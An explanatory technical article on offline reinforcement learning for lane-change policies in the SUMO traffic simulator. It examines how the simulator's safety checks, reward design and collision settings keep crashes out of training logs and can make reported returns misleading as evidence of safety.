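# Safety of off-policy reinforcement learning trained on data from a rule-based driving controller with a built-in safety module

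## How such a driving policy is built

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions from numerical rewards. A designer writes a rule that scores every step, and the learning algorithm looks for behaviour with a high total score. In driving research, the program usually controls one car in a traffic simulator. It learns a policy, which is a rule that picks a manoeuvre for each traffic situation.

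Researchers often train the policy on a log of a simple hand-written controller driving the simulated car, so the policy does not have to gather its own experience. Some simulators also contain a safety module, a layer of fixed rules that checks each requested manoeuvre and blocks the dangerous ones. Combining the two takes little effort and produces many hours of orderly driving, but the log contains almost no collisions or near misses, which makes the finished policy hard to judge. When the car drives well, the policy may have learned to avoid danger, or the module may be blocking its dangerous manoeuvres.

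Two studies from the University of Freiburg and the carmaker BMW illustrate the method clearly. *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, July 2019) describes training a policy to change lanes on a simulated motorway. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, September 2019) applies the same method with different neural networks and a harder road. Both studies used SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator.

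### A car with three choices

A car in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway is stuck behind a slower one. Every two seconds, the policy chooses one of three actions: keep the lane, move left or move right. It bases this choice on the state, which here consists of the car's own speed, whether a lane exists on either side, and the distance, relative speed and lane of every vehicle within sensor range. Two seconds later, the car is in a new state and the simulator returns a reward, which is a single number. The state, action, reward and next state together make one transition, and a log is a long list of transitions.

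This setting is formally called a Markov decision process. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on learning from stored data, defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Traffic fits this assumption roughly at best, because a driver who is about to cut in may give no sign of it in position or speed.

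The reward in both 2019 studies was

r = 1 − |v − v_desired| / v_desired − p

where v is the car's speed, v_desired is the speed it should reach, and p is 0.01 if the action is a lane change and 0 otherwise. A car at its desired speed that stays in its lane earns 1 per step. Any departure from that speed, up or down, lowers the reward in proportion.

The discount factor γ sets the weight of future rewards. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k. With γ = 0.9 and two-second steps, a reward twenty seconds away counts for about a third as much as one received now.

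An action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A made-up example shows how this value differs between staying in lane, moving left and moving right. The desired speed is 24 metres per second, but a slow car ahead holds ours to 19.2, so each step gives a reward of 0.8. The left lane is empty. Moving right would put us behind a car doing 12 metres per second and cut the reward to 0.5 per step. The example assumes that each situation lasts forever once entered and that the discount factor γ is 0.9.

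- Keeping the lane earns 0.8 at every step, which sums to 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.0.
- Moving left earns 0.79 now and 1 at every later step, so its value is 0.79 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.79.
- Moving right earns 0.79 now and 0.5 at every later step, which makes 0.79 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.29.

The best action is to move left, and the charge of 0.01 hardly matters beside the gain in speed.

Nobody gives the learner these values. In Q-learning a neural network starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects them one transition at a time. For each logged transition the algorithm computes a learning target,

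y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there. Say the log contains a move to the left with reward 0.79, and in the state that followed the network currently estimates 9.0 for keeping the lane, 8.6 for moving left and 8.1 for moving right. The target is 0.79 + 0.9 × 9.0 = 8.89. If the network's present estimate for the original move is 8.2, training adjusts the weights so that the estimate creeps up towards 8.89. Over millions of such corrections, information about later rewards works its way back to earlier decisions. The finished policy simply takes whichever action has the highest value.

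Huegle and colleagues used two common methods to stabilise training. A slowly updated copy of the network supplies the values inside the target, so that the target does not change sharply with every correction. They also trained two such pairs of networks and used the smaller of the two predictions, because the maximum in the formula tends to select estimates that are too high. This overestimation is worse for actions that the log never shows in a given state, because no transition corrects their estimates.

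### Who drives while the data accumulate

The target does not depend on which policy chose the logged action. The update needs the action, its reward and the next state, and it uses the network's own estimates for the rest. A learner can therefore improve its policy using driving data from a different policy, which is what "off-policy" means.

Offline learning is stricter than the usual off-policy set-up, in which, as Levine and colleagues describe it, the program keeps driving while it learns. In the usual set-up, each new version of the policy adds its experience to a replay buffer, and training draws on everything stored there. If an early version wrongly rates a risky lane change as excellent, a later version will try it, and the poor result will enter the buffer, where training can use it to correct the estimate. In offline learning, the buffer is complete before training starts. The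 policy first drives after training ends, so until then new experience cannot correct its mistaken estimates.

Any off-policy algorithm can in principle run offline, using a buffer filled in advance and no new driving steps. Levine and colleagues warn that this often works badly. They also point out that no offline algorithm can explore, so if the log contains nothing from the regions of high reward, the learner may have no way to discover them. Their point is about missed rewards, but it also applies to collisions, because a log without collisions gives no direct evidence of what leads to one.

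In the 2019 studies, two separate pieces of software determined what went into the buffer. The data-collecting controller (called the "behaviour policy" in the literature) proposed a manoeuvre, and the safety module then checked it. If the controller proposed moving left while another car was alongside, the module blocked the move and the car stayed in its lane. In that case the proposed action was "move left" and the executed action was "keep lane". After training, the learned policy proposes manoeuvres in place of the controller. Whether to keep the safety module is a separate decision.

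A low-level speed controller accelerated the car towards its desired speed. The safety module kept the distance to the vehicle in front and could also block lane changes. The policy did not control the accelerator or the brake, so it could learn only when to request a lane change.

### The lane-change study of July 2019

Huegle and colleagues set out to design a network that could handle a changing number of surrounding vehicles, because an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size. Earlier designs included only the nearest few vehicles or represented the scene as a grid, and either approach could leave out a relevant vehicle.

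Huegle and colleagues used an architecture called Deep Sets to handle a varying number of surrounding vehicles, and named the whole algorithm DeepSet-Q. A small network converts each surrounding vehicle's distance, relative speed and relative lane into a list of 80 numbers. The program adds these lists element by element, so the sum has the same length for any number of vehicles and doesn't depend on their order. A second network processes the sum, and a third combines the result with the car's own speed and lane information and outputs three action values.

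The road was a three-lane circular motorway 1,000 metres around, and the sensors reached 80 metres ahead and behind. Other drivers varied in their top speed, their eagerness to change lanes to gain time, and their willingness to cooperate. An agent collected the data by driving among 30 to 60 vehicles with SUMO's safety module switched on, making a random lane change to the left or right whenever it could. It logged 500,000 transitions of two seconds each, or about 278 hours of driving.

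Changing lanes at random is poor driving, but it produces good training data. A careful driver would have made only sensible lane changes, while the random driver also made pointless ones, so the network could compare good and bad moves across many traffic situations. However, the bad moves only put the car behind slower traffic, and the data contained no lane changes that SUMO's checks classified as dangerous.

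Huegle and colleagues also tried PPO, an algorithm that learns only from the current policy's own driving. They dropped it because it needed more training and because such methods are harder to apply to real cars, where a partly trained policy would have to drive.

Huegle and colleagues tested each trained policy in 260 scenarios, with twenty random arrangements at each of thirteen traffic levels from 30 to 90 vehicles. Six of these levels had more traffic than any scenario in the log. Besides Deep Sets, they compared a network whose input was a fixed list of up to 20 neighbours, a convolutional network whose input was a top-down grid, and Set2Set, a recurrent network that processes the whole set of vehicles several times, giving some vehicles more weight than others on each pass. They trained each design ten times. They also ran SUMO's rule-based lane-change model, LC2013, and a car that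 never changed lanes.

They then repeated the training on a second log of 500,000 transitions in which no scene had more than six surrounding vehicles. Each cell in the table gives the mean return (the total reward per scenario) after training on the full log, then on the second log.

| Network input | 30 vehicles | 50 vehicles | 70 vehicles | 90 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sets | 215.51 / 213.91 | 177.01 / 171.46 | 143.93 / 136.11 | 126.70 / 117.05 |
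| Grid (convolutional) | 203.20 / 179.60 | 164.54 / 141.21 | 136.41 / 116.89 | 123.90 / 106.57 |
| Fixed list | 201.59 / 187.26 | 163.17 / 148.33 | 134.47 / 120.83 | 121.21 / 113.40 |
| Set2Set | 164.99 / 150.06 | 134.15 / 122.09 | 115.43 / 108.56 | 109.98 / 103.56 |

Deep Sets had the highest return at every density in the table, and it also beat the rule-based drivers. Returns fall and the gaps between designs shrink as traffic gets denser, because a car boxed in by slow traffic cannot reach its desired speed under any policy. At 90 vehicles, Deep Sets led the grid by less than three points, with standard deviations of 4.14 and 1.7.

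The test with the six-vehicle log is more interesting because the policies faced situations missing from their training data. Deep Sets lost less than 1% of its return at 30 vehicles and about 8% at 90, while the convolutional network lost between 12% and 14%. Huegle and colleagues concluded that Deep Sets generalise better to unseen situations, and the results support this for crowded traffic. However, the results varied more between training runs. At 50 vehicles, the standard deviation for Deep Sets tripled from 2.35 to 7.17.

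"Unseen" here means only that the scenes had more cars than the logged ones. The safety module was active in both. If a policy trained on sparse traffic misjudged a gap in dense traffic and selected a dangerous lane change, the module kept the car in its lane, and the car lost a little time. The test can therefore show that a policy drives slowly in dense traffic, but not that it would have crashed there without the module.

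Huegle and colleagues also moved the policies from the three-lane road to a five-lane one, where the convolutional network did worse than Deep Sets in heavy traffic. They suggested that this was because the network's grid is only five lanes wide and centred on the car, so it cannot show the rightmost lane when the car is in the leftmost, but they said this hypothesis needed more analysis. In another test, they added random noise, at two levels, to the distances and relative speeds of the surrounding vehicles, while assuming that the car always knew which lane each vehicle was in. Performance dropped only a little. However, the noise went into the policy's inputs, and SUMO's safety checks presumably still used the simulator's exact positions, whereas a real car's safety module would also have to rely on imperfect sensors.

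### Graphs and fast lanes, September 2019

Deep Sets processes each vehicle separately and then adds up the results, so it cannot explicitly represent one car blocking another. In the September study, Huegle and colleagues replaced it with a graph network and called this version Graph-Q. Each vehicle is a node linked to the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in its own lane and the neighbouring lanes, and shorter links have more weight. A further version, DeepScene-Q, accepts several kinds of object at once, such as vehicles and lanes.

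The training recipe did not change. The log again held 500,000 transitions, collected by an agent that changed lanes at random whenever possible, with the safety module on. The study calls this agent "rule-based", but it is different from LC2013, the lane-change model that the study uses as a baseline and also calls a "rule-based controller".

On the three-lane motorway, Graph-Q did better than Deep Sets except in very light traffic, where vehicles seldom affect each other. With 90 vehicles, the difference was clear (p = 0.0011). Graph-Q's lead over VBIN, another interaction-aware network, was less certain (p = 0.0848). Huegle and colleagues counted it as significant because they used a threshold of 0.1, which is looser than most researchers would accept.

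The harder road, called Fast Lanes, had the same three continuous lanes and an extra fast lane along two 250-metre stretches. Traffic signs announced the start and end of each stretch from 200 metres away. One vehicle in ten was a truck and one in twenty was a motorcycle. A vehicle that reached the end of a fast lane had to slow down, and if necessary stop, until it could merge.

Here the learned policy spent 39.0% of its driving time in the fast lane, while cars under the LC2013 baseline rarely used it. The fast lane exists along only half of the circuit, so 39.0% is close to the most one could expect. A version of the network that received information only about the car's own lane and the two beside it did much worse because its input did not include the fast lane.

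This is the best evidence in either study for what the method can do. The collector chose its actions at random, but it moved in and out of the fast lane often enough for the log to show that cars go faster there. Q-learning combined those fragments into a strategy that neither the collector nor the hand-written baseline followed. Random driving could not provide similar data about side-on collisions, because the safety module prevented them.

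### What the returns measure

The reward is based on the car's speed, with a small penalty for lane changes. It has no term for collisions, near misses or uncomfortable gaps. As long as the car stays below twice its desired speed, the lowest possible reward is −0.01, which occurs when a stationary car requests a lane change. If a crash brought the car to a standstill, the reward would be the same as in a traffic jam.

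Huegle and colleagues noted that they left factors such as jerk and cooperativeness out of the reward for simplicity. Leaving out a collision penalty was also reasonable in this set-up, because the safety module kept collisions out of the log. Adding a large penalty for crashing would have produced nearly the same 500,000 reward values. Repairing such a policy by changing the reward formula would therefore also require training data that includes crashes.

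The module was also active during evaluation. Huegle and colleagues define the actions so that the agent keeps its lane if the chosen action is unsafe. Choosing "left" therefore means "move left if the module allows it", both in the logged data and in the test. A policy that constantly chose unsafe lane changes could still score well if the lane changes the module allowed were useful. The reported results do not include how often the module overrode the agent, so a reader cannot tell whether the policy avoids dangerous gaps itself or relies on the module to block them.

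The studies compared network architectures, and the comparison is fair because every architecture drove with the same safety module. They were not designed to show that any of the policies would be safe without it. Problems arise when someone reads the returns as a safety result or puts one of these policies in a car whose safety layer works differently.

### The recipe after 2019

The Freiburg group kept the reward and the safety module in its next study, *Deep Surrogate Q-Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues, 2020), which addressed the limited number of lane changes test drivers can make on real roads. In simulation, a driver that changed lanes as often as possible did so in 20% of its steps, against 5% for a more realistic driver. At the higher rate, the 2019 logs would contain around 100,000 lane changes. The group therefore also used the lane changes of all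 the surrounding drivers for learning, scoring each lane change with the agent's own reward function.

In that work, when the logging car never changed lanes, DeepSet-Q learned to stay in its lane and drove much more slowly than the new method, which could also use data from the other cars. This matters for safety because a log provides no basis for valuing actions it doesn't contain, though the outcome here was harmless. The group also trained a policy on about 18,000 transitions from highD, a set of drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. It did about as well in SUMO as a policy trained on 50,000 simulated transitions. Around the same time, the group developed constrained Q-learning, which includes safety rules in the learning target.

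In *Optimizing Trajectories for Highway Driving with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mirchevska, Werling and Boedecker (2022) again collected about 500,000 samples with random actions in SUMO. This time the policy chose whole trajectories, and the data included collisions and departures from the road. Each of these failures earned a reward of −0.5 and ended the episode. In the test, an unsafe trajectory also ended the scenario as a failure, whereas the 2019 safety module would have replaced the action with a harmless one.

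Mirchevska and colleagues then varied the share of failures in the training data. Policies trained without failures never learned to avoid collisions and crashed after about five seconds. Policies trained on the other mixtures completed the scenario. The best results came when roughly 30% of the samples ended in failure, while a larger share made the car overcautious and slow. Learning to stay on the road took far fewer examples than learning to avoid other cars. About 4% of the data showed the car leaving the road, and about 26% showed collisions. The experiment covers one kind of scenario, with 50 vehicles and five policies per mixture, and the five-second figure may not carry over to lane-change policies whose speed controller brakes for them. Still, no other study in this line of work has come as close to measuring how training on a collision-free log affects a policy.

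The 2019 method combined a controller that changes lanes at random, a safety module, a fixed log of driving data and a reward with no term for crashes. Recent research rarely uses this full combination, but its parts are still in use.

Rule-based vetoes are common. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) describes a learner that explores under the safety check of MOBIL, a standard lane-change model. The check sets the probability of a lane change to zero when the gaps are too small. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) combines a similar filter for heavy trucks with a safety term in the reward. The filter checks the gap to the vehicle ahead in the current lane and to the vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane. Unlike the 2019 reward,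 this reward also encourages the learner to avoid danger.

Hand-written controllers are also still used to fill replay buffers, though usually as a starting point. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) simulated a trap in which two slow vehicles box the car in, and it must brake, drop back and go around to escape. A simple rule-based controller escaped every time. They logged 200 episodes of its driving and used a reward with a penalty of 10 for any accident. Conservative Q-learning, an offline method that keeps its estimates low for actions outside the data, trained on that log and never escaped. When the program could also drive for itself during training, guided by the controller's log and a temporary pull towards the controller's choices, it escaped every time without a collision.

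The offline method did not produce a successful policy, even though every episode in its training data ended in an escape. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the method keeping the policy close to the data. That cannot be the full explanation, because a policy that stayed close to the data should also have escaped.

*RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that must act in real time, reports a similar result outside motorway driving. It includes an offline policy trained on the routes of a hand-designed planner that avoids collisions. Adding the learned policy's own trajectories to the data and retraining improved both success and safety, probably because those trajectories contain situations the planner rarely got into.

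Some datasets deliberately include failures. Part of the data for *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL* (2025) comes from driving policies with added noise and from a policy that acts at random. The random policy's runs lasted 7.6 frames on average, compared with 11.3 for a mildly noisy policy, because random driving soon leads to an event that ends the run.

Much offline work has moved from simulated controllers to recordings of human drivers. *From Imitation to Optimization* (2025) applies conservative Q-learning to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and reports a more robust policy than plain imitation produces. In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026) tested an offline method on the driving benchmarks nuPlan and InterPlan and on real trucks. They show that a manoeuvre can be common in the data and still be a bad match for what the surrounding vehicles did in a particular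 scene. Human drivers also avoid most collisions, even without SUMO's safety module, so their logs still contain few failures.

The largest departure from this method is to train without logged data. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) had simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves, with penalties for hitting each other or the edge of the road. One of their two networks still uses Deep Sets to process the surrounding traffic. It trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving, about 20,000 times as much as the 2019 logs contain, and learned from crashes as well.

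## What the simulator's safety layer removes from the data

What Huegle and colleagues call the "SUMO safety module" is a set of checks spread over different parts of the program. One check limits how fast a car may approach the car ahead. Another blocks lane changes into gaps that are too small. Two numerical settings switch these checks on and off for each vehicle, and separate code handles any collision that still happens. The checks, settings and collision code together determine which transitions can get into the log. SUMO has changed since 2019, so numbers calculated from its current code may differ slightly from those produced by the version the two studies used.

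### The safe speed

SUMO's default rule for following another car goes back to the physicist Stefan Krauß. As Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, explain, the program computes in every time step the highest speed from which a car could still stop behind the car in front, even if that car braked to a standstill. The condition is

v²/(2b) + v·τ ≤ V²/(2B) + g

where v and b are the follower's speed and braking rate, V and B are the leader's, g is the gap between them, and τ is the headway, a time allowance for reacting. The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop. The right side is the leader's stopping distance plus the gap. If both cars brake equally hard, solving for v gives the safe speed:

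v_safe = −bτ + √((bτ)² + V² + 2bg)

The 2019 studies used a braking rate of 4.5 m/s² and a headway of 0.5 seconds. Behind a car doing 12 m/s, the formula allows 24.0 m/s at a gap of 60 m, 20.3 m/s at 40 m, 15.9 m/s at 20 m and 12 m/s at 6 m. A car closing on slower traffic slides down this scale and settles 6 m behind the other car, plus a minimum gap of 2 m that SUMO always keeps free. (SUMO uses a version of the formula adapted to its time steps, so its values differ a little.)

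SUMO sets the car's next speed to the lowest of the safe speed, the car's top speed, and the speed it can reach with its acceleration. It then subtracts a random amount to imitate imperfect driving. This can only slow the car down, so a simulated driver may dawdle but will not follow more closely than the formula permits.

In the log, speed and reward fall gradually as the car approaches a slower one. Keeping the lane never ends in a rear-end collision, whatever the policy does.

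Krauß proved that this rule prevents crashes if the time step does not exceed the headway, the follower cannot brake harder than the leader, and the cars start from a safe arrangement. The braking condition is needed because the formula compares only the positions where the two cars finally stop. Without it, the formula would allow a follower with stronger brakes to brake so late that it hits the leader, because its calculated stopping point is still behind the leader's. SUMO avoids this by assuming that the leader brakes at least as hard as the follower can. In the September study, trucks brake at 2.25 m/s² and cars at 4.5 m/s², so a car behind a truck leaves more room than it needs.

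### The gap check before a lane change

A lane change puts the car behind a new leader and in front of a new follower. This can violate the requirement that cars start in a safe arrangement, so SUMO checks both neighbours before allowing the change.

SUMO's lane-change code finds the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in the target lane and subtracts the minimum gap from the distance to each. If either result is negative, the code treats the vehicles as overlapping and blocks the change, so a car 1.5 m away, measured bumper to bumper, counts as overlapping. If there is no overlap, the code computes the gap the car behind would need to follow the lane-changing car, and blocks the change if the actual gap is smaller. It then does the same check for the gap the lane-changing car would need to follow the car ahead.

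The required room is the follower's stopping distance, including the headway, minus the leader's stopping distance. A convenient approximation, which ignores SUMO's time steps, is

gap ≈ v·τ + (v² − v_leader²)/(2b)

With both cars at 24 m/s, this gives 12 m. Behind a leader at 12 m/s it gives 12 + 48 = 60 m.

The function getSecureGap in *MSCFModel.cpp*, SUMO's source file for car-following, adds up the braking distance one time step at a time. At half-second steps, a car braking at 4.5 m/s² loses 2.25 m/s per step. From 24 m/s, it covers 12 m during the headway and 58.1 m while braking, for a total of 70.1 m. The leader, starting at 12 m/s, stops within 13.1 m. The required gap is the difference, 57.0 m, so the approximation overestimates it by 3 m in this example. The approximation matches exactly if the user selects SUMO's alternative "ballistic" method of updating positions.

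The table shows the required gap in metres for several pairs of speeds, first as SUMO's function computes it and then from the approximation. Neither value includes the additional 2 m minimum gap.

| Speed of the car behind | Car ahead at 12 m/s | Car ahead at 18 m/s | Car ahead at 24 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m/s | 6.0 / 6.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 18 m/s | 27.4 / 29.0 | 9.0 / 9.0 | 0 / 0 |
| 24 m/s | 57.0 / 60.0 | 38.6 / 40.0 | 12.0 / 12.0 |

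The zeros mean that a slow car may move in 2 m behind a faster one, because the faster car would take much longer to stop. SUMO can drop the headway allowance if the car behind is already braking, which reduces the 57 m requirement to 45 m at full braking.

### The empty region

Suppose a car travelling at 18 m/s is about to move into the left lane, between a car ahead at 12 m/s and one behind at 24 m/s. It needs 27.4 m ahead, 38.6 m behind, a minimum gap at each end, and 4.5 m for its own length, so the space between the other two cars must be at least 74.5 m long. If all three cars drive at 24 m/s, 32.5 m is enough.

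The log contains no lane changes into smaller gaps. It does contain many states with such a gap next to the car, since this happens constantly in traffic, but the car stayed in its lane in all of them.

The data also lacks the states that would have followed the removed actions. For example, it never shows a car doing 24 m/s only 15 m behind one doing 12 m/s, because the safe-speed rule keeps cars from driving into that position and the gap check keeps them from creating it by cutting in. A learner therefore has no data on this situation or its outcome. It also can't tell where the unsafe region begins, since the log may contain a lane change at 58 m and none at 56 m, and every recorded change went well.

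The size of the missing region depends on the traffic. In the September study, Huegle and colleagues list a top speed of 10 m/s for the agent and 2 to 4 m/s for trucks. At those speeds, moving in behind a truck travelling at 3 m/s requires a gap of only 13.4 m, so the missing region is much smaller in a log recorded with the same safety settings.

Denser traffic probably also led the module to block a larger share of requests in the crowded tests than during data collection. On the July study's ring road, 60 evenly spread vehicles (the most in any logged scene) leave about 45 m between neighbours in a lane, and the 90 vehicles in the densest tests leave about 29 m. Cars need less room in dense traffic because they drive more slowly (20.5 m if everyone drives at 12 m/s), but they still have less to spare.

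The module can also block a lane change because of a car that is outside the policy's sensor range and therefore absent from the logged state. The July settings allow other drivers top speeds of up to 29 m/s. If a car approaches from behind at that speed while the agent is doing 12 m/s, SUMO requires a gap of 87.6 m, but the policy's sensors reach only 80 m. Two log entries with the same state and the same request may therefore end in different lanes for no reason that the learner could find.

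### Speed mode

An outside program, such as a learned policy, controls SUMO's vehicles through the TraCI interface. Each vehicle has a speed mode, a number whose binary digits turn individual checks on or off. SUMO's *Change Vehicle State* page defines the digits as follows.

| Bit | Value | Effect when the bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Holds a requested speed to the safe speed |
| 1 | 2 | Enforces the maximum acceleration |
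| 2 | 4 | Enforces the maximum deceleration |
| 3 | 8 | Gives way to vehicles approaching a junction with priority |
| 4 | 16 | Brakes hard to avoid passing a red light |
| 5 | 32 | Ignores right of way for vehicles already inside the junction |
| 6 | 64 | Ignores the speed limit |

The default is 31, the sum of the first five values, and it switches every check on. Bits 5 and 6 work in reverse, so a user who sets the mode to 0 to disable every check leaves two running. Setting it to 96 disables them all.

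Even with all checks on, a car can exceed the safe speed. In *Questions about lane change mode (0xb6) and speed mode (0xb3)*, a thread on SUMO's mailing list, Jakob (2018) explains that the deceleration limit takes priority over the safe speed, which takes priority over the acceleration limit. For example, if a car travelling at 24 m/s ends up 20 m behind one travelling at 12 m/s, its safe speed is 15.9 m/s. Emergency braking at 9 m/s² slows it by only 4.5 m/s in half a second, to 19.5 m/s.

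Bits 0 to 2 apply to speeds that the outside program requests. The 2019 policies requested only lane changes, on a road without junctions, so most of these bits probably had no influence on the data. They would matter a great deal in a log of city driving. If a policy requests 10 m/s towards a junction where another vehicle has priority, the right-of-way check makes the car give way. The transition then records the action "drive on" with a harmless wait as its result, and the log shows no consequence of ignoring priority. With bit 3 off, the same request could end in a collision.

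### Lane-change mode

The lane-change mode is a 12-digit binary number, read in pairs of digits. Five of the six pairs control lane changes that SUMO's own driver model may make to stay on its route, let others in, drive faster, keep right, or shift sideways within a lane. For each of these reasons, 00 forbids the change, 01 allows it only if it does not conflict with a TraCI request, and 10 allows it even if it does.

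Bits 8 and 9 determine how strictly SUMO checks the lane changes that an outside program requests. The mode numbers in the table switch off all of SUMO's own lane changes.

| Mode | Bits 9 and 8 | Check on a requested lane change | Cars adjust speed to make it possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | None | Yes |
| 256 | 01 | Overlap only | Yes |
| 512 | 10 | Overlap and required gaps | Yes |
| 768 | 11 | Overlap and required gaps | No |

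The default mode, 1621, treats requests as mode 512 does but also lets SUMO change lanes on its own when this doesn't conflict with a request. If the controlling program sends no command when the policy chooses "keep lane", SUMO may move the car to a faster lane, and the gain in speed will be recorded as a result of keeping the lane. Using mode 512 or explicitly requesting the current lane prevents this. Huegle and colleagues do not report which mode they used.

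Mode 256, which SUMO's documentation describes as "collision avoidance", allows some lane changes that mode 512 blocks because the gap is too small. In one example, the agent drives at 12 m/s and requests a move to the left lane, where a car 4 m behind is travelling at 24 m/s. Subtracting the minimum gap leaves 2 m. Mode 512 blocks the change because it requires 57 m, but mode 256 allows it because the cars don't overlap. Half a second later, the other car is 3.75 m closer, even though it has braked as hard as it can, to 19.5 m/s.

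A SUMO user ran into this problem, and Erdmann (2022), in *Collisions even with collision avoidance?*, explained that mode 256 prevents only collisions at the moment of the lane change. The mode is meant for programs that also control the vehicles' speeds and can coordinate a tight manoeuvre. A log collected in mode 256 would therefore contain some of the dangerous cut-ins that are missing from the 2019 data, so "safety checks on" is too vague to describe any dataset.

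The timing of lane-change requests also makes it harder to tell which actions the safety module removed. A TraCI request stays active for a duration that the programmer sets, and SUMO keeps attempting the lane change until the request expires. If a request in the 2019 studies lasted for the full two seconds between decisions, or four simulator steps, SUMO could block the lane change in the first step and carry it out in the third, after the surrounding cars had made room. The module would then have delayed the action without replacing it.

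### What a collision does to the log

By default, SUMO registers a collision as soon as the gap between two cars in a lane falls below the minimum gap, even if they never touch. According to SUMO's *Safety* page, this is meant to detect faults in the default car-following model, which should always keep that distance. The default minimum gap is 2.5 m, and the 2019 studies used 2 m. In the cut-in example above, the bumpers are still 25 cm apart when SUMO records the collision. Setting `collision.mingap-factor` to 0 makes SUMO register a collision only when cars touch.

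When SUMO registers a collision, it by default "teleports" the following car, moving it to the next stretch of road along its route. *Teleport*, a post to the mailing list, quotes a typical warning, in which a car is reported as colliding with a gap of −0.07 m and reappears on another stretch in the same hundredth of a second. SUMO subtracts the minimum gap before it reports this figure, so with standard settings the two cars were still 2.43 m apart.

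If the agent's car is the follower, teleporting can give a crash a higher value than safe driving. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.9, staying behind a slow car was worth 8.0 and overtaking it was worth 9.79. If the agent instead hits the slow car and is teleported to an empty stretch where it can drive at its desired speed, a state worth 10, the learning target for that transition is 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. This is slightly more than the value of overtaking because the crash avoids the penalty for changing lanes.

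If the agent cuts in and the car behind hits it, the simulator removes that car because it is the follower. The agent's transition looks normal, and the traffic behind it becomes lighter. This is the type of collision a lane-change policy is most likely to cause, but a log of the agent's states, actions and rewards would not show it.

SUMO offers three other responses to a collision. With "warn" it prints a message and lets both cars drive on, and with "none" it does nothing. In both cases the next state comes from cars that may be overlapping. With "remove" it deletes both vehicles, so the agent has no next state. If the logging program marks such a step as final, the learning target is the immediate reward of 0.8, with no future value. This is far below the 8.0 for staying in lane, so the crash is heavily penalized even though the reward formula has no term for crashes.

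A further option stops the cars for a set time before the response takes effect, so traffic queues behind them. Even with this option, SUMO does not simulate the physics of a crash. Its collision code ignores the cars' masses. In a rear-end collision, the striking car slows to the other car's speed. In a side collision, both cars lose half their speed, and in a frontal collision, both stop.

A count of zero collisions can also result from how SUMO checks for them. SUMO checks for collisions within junctions only if the user turns this on, and it skips some pairs of cars that are both partway through a lane change. Under the default collision response, it also ignores any vehicle that an outside program has placed by coordinates with the moveToXY command in the last ten seconds. A researcher who steers the agent's car this way could drive it through other vehicles without SUMO recording a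 collision.

The option time-to-teleport, which some users set to prevent teleporting, covers only traffic jams and deadlocks (Jakob, 2018, *Question Regarding Teleporting*). Collisions have their own option, collision.action. SUMO can also write every collision to one file and every lane change, with its actual and required gaps, to another. The lane-change file makes it possible to measure the edge of the empty region directly.

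### When collisions still occur

With the default model, the most basic cause is a headway shorter than the time step, because a car then holds its speed for longer than the formula allows for. The 2019 settings use half a second for both, which is exactly at the limit.

The same problem arises if the interval between a vehicle's speed updates, which SUMO calls the action step length, is longer than the simulator's time step. The July study gives an "action step length" of 2 seconds for the agent but doesn't specify whether this is SUMO's parameter or only the time between the policy's decisions. It is more likely the time between decisions, which would be harmless. If it is SUMO's parameter, the agent's car could be following another at 24 m/s with a 12 m gap and fail to react for two seconds while the leader braked. The gap would shrink to 3 m and the leader's speed to 15 m/s. The agent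 would then need 32 m to stop with emergency braking but would have only 28 m, or 30 m with the minimum gap, so it would hit the leader.

This calculation uses an emergency braking rate of 9 m/s², which SUMO's *Car-Following-Models* page lists as the default for cars. SUMO's safety page says the default is the ordinary braking rate, which would be 4.5 m/s² here. Because of this discrepancy, it is safer to set the rate explicitly when relying on the figure.

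Other collisions require deliberate changes. Users can add errors to a driver's perception of gaps and speeds, make a vehicle's brakes appear weaker to others than they are, or tell a driver to ignore particular vehicles. The parameter lcAssertive divides the gap required for a lane change, so a value of 2 reduces a required gap of 57 m to 28.5 m. Users can also set the probability that drivers run red lights or ignore right of way at junctions. An outside program can switch off the checks and force a dangerous speed or lane change.

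Erdmann and Wagner consider such intentional collisions desirable because they widen the range of situations that SUMO can simulate. But they warn that turning these tools into a proper model of traffic safety takes considerable work, especially for perception errors, because researchers can observe how a driver reacts but not what the driver perceived. Data produced with these options can give a learner examples of crashes, but the frequency of each type of crash depends mostly on the numbers the user entered.

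### Traffic that makes way

The other cars follow the same rules, which also makes the data look safer. Each has exact information about the speed, distance and braking ability of the car ahead, and with the 2019 settings it responds within half a second.

The required gaps are safe only for drivers like these. At 24 m/s (86 km/h), the gap check allows a car to move in 12 m plus the minimum gap ahead of another. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would need 36 m. So the log not only lacks the lane changes that SUMO blocked as dangerous, but also contains many that it allowed and that could cause a crash on a real motorway, recorded as having no consequences.

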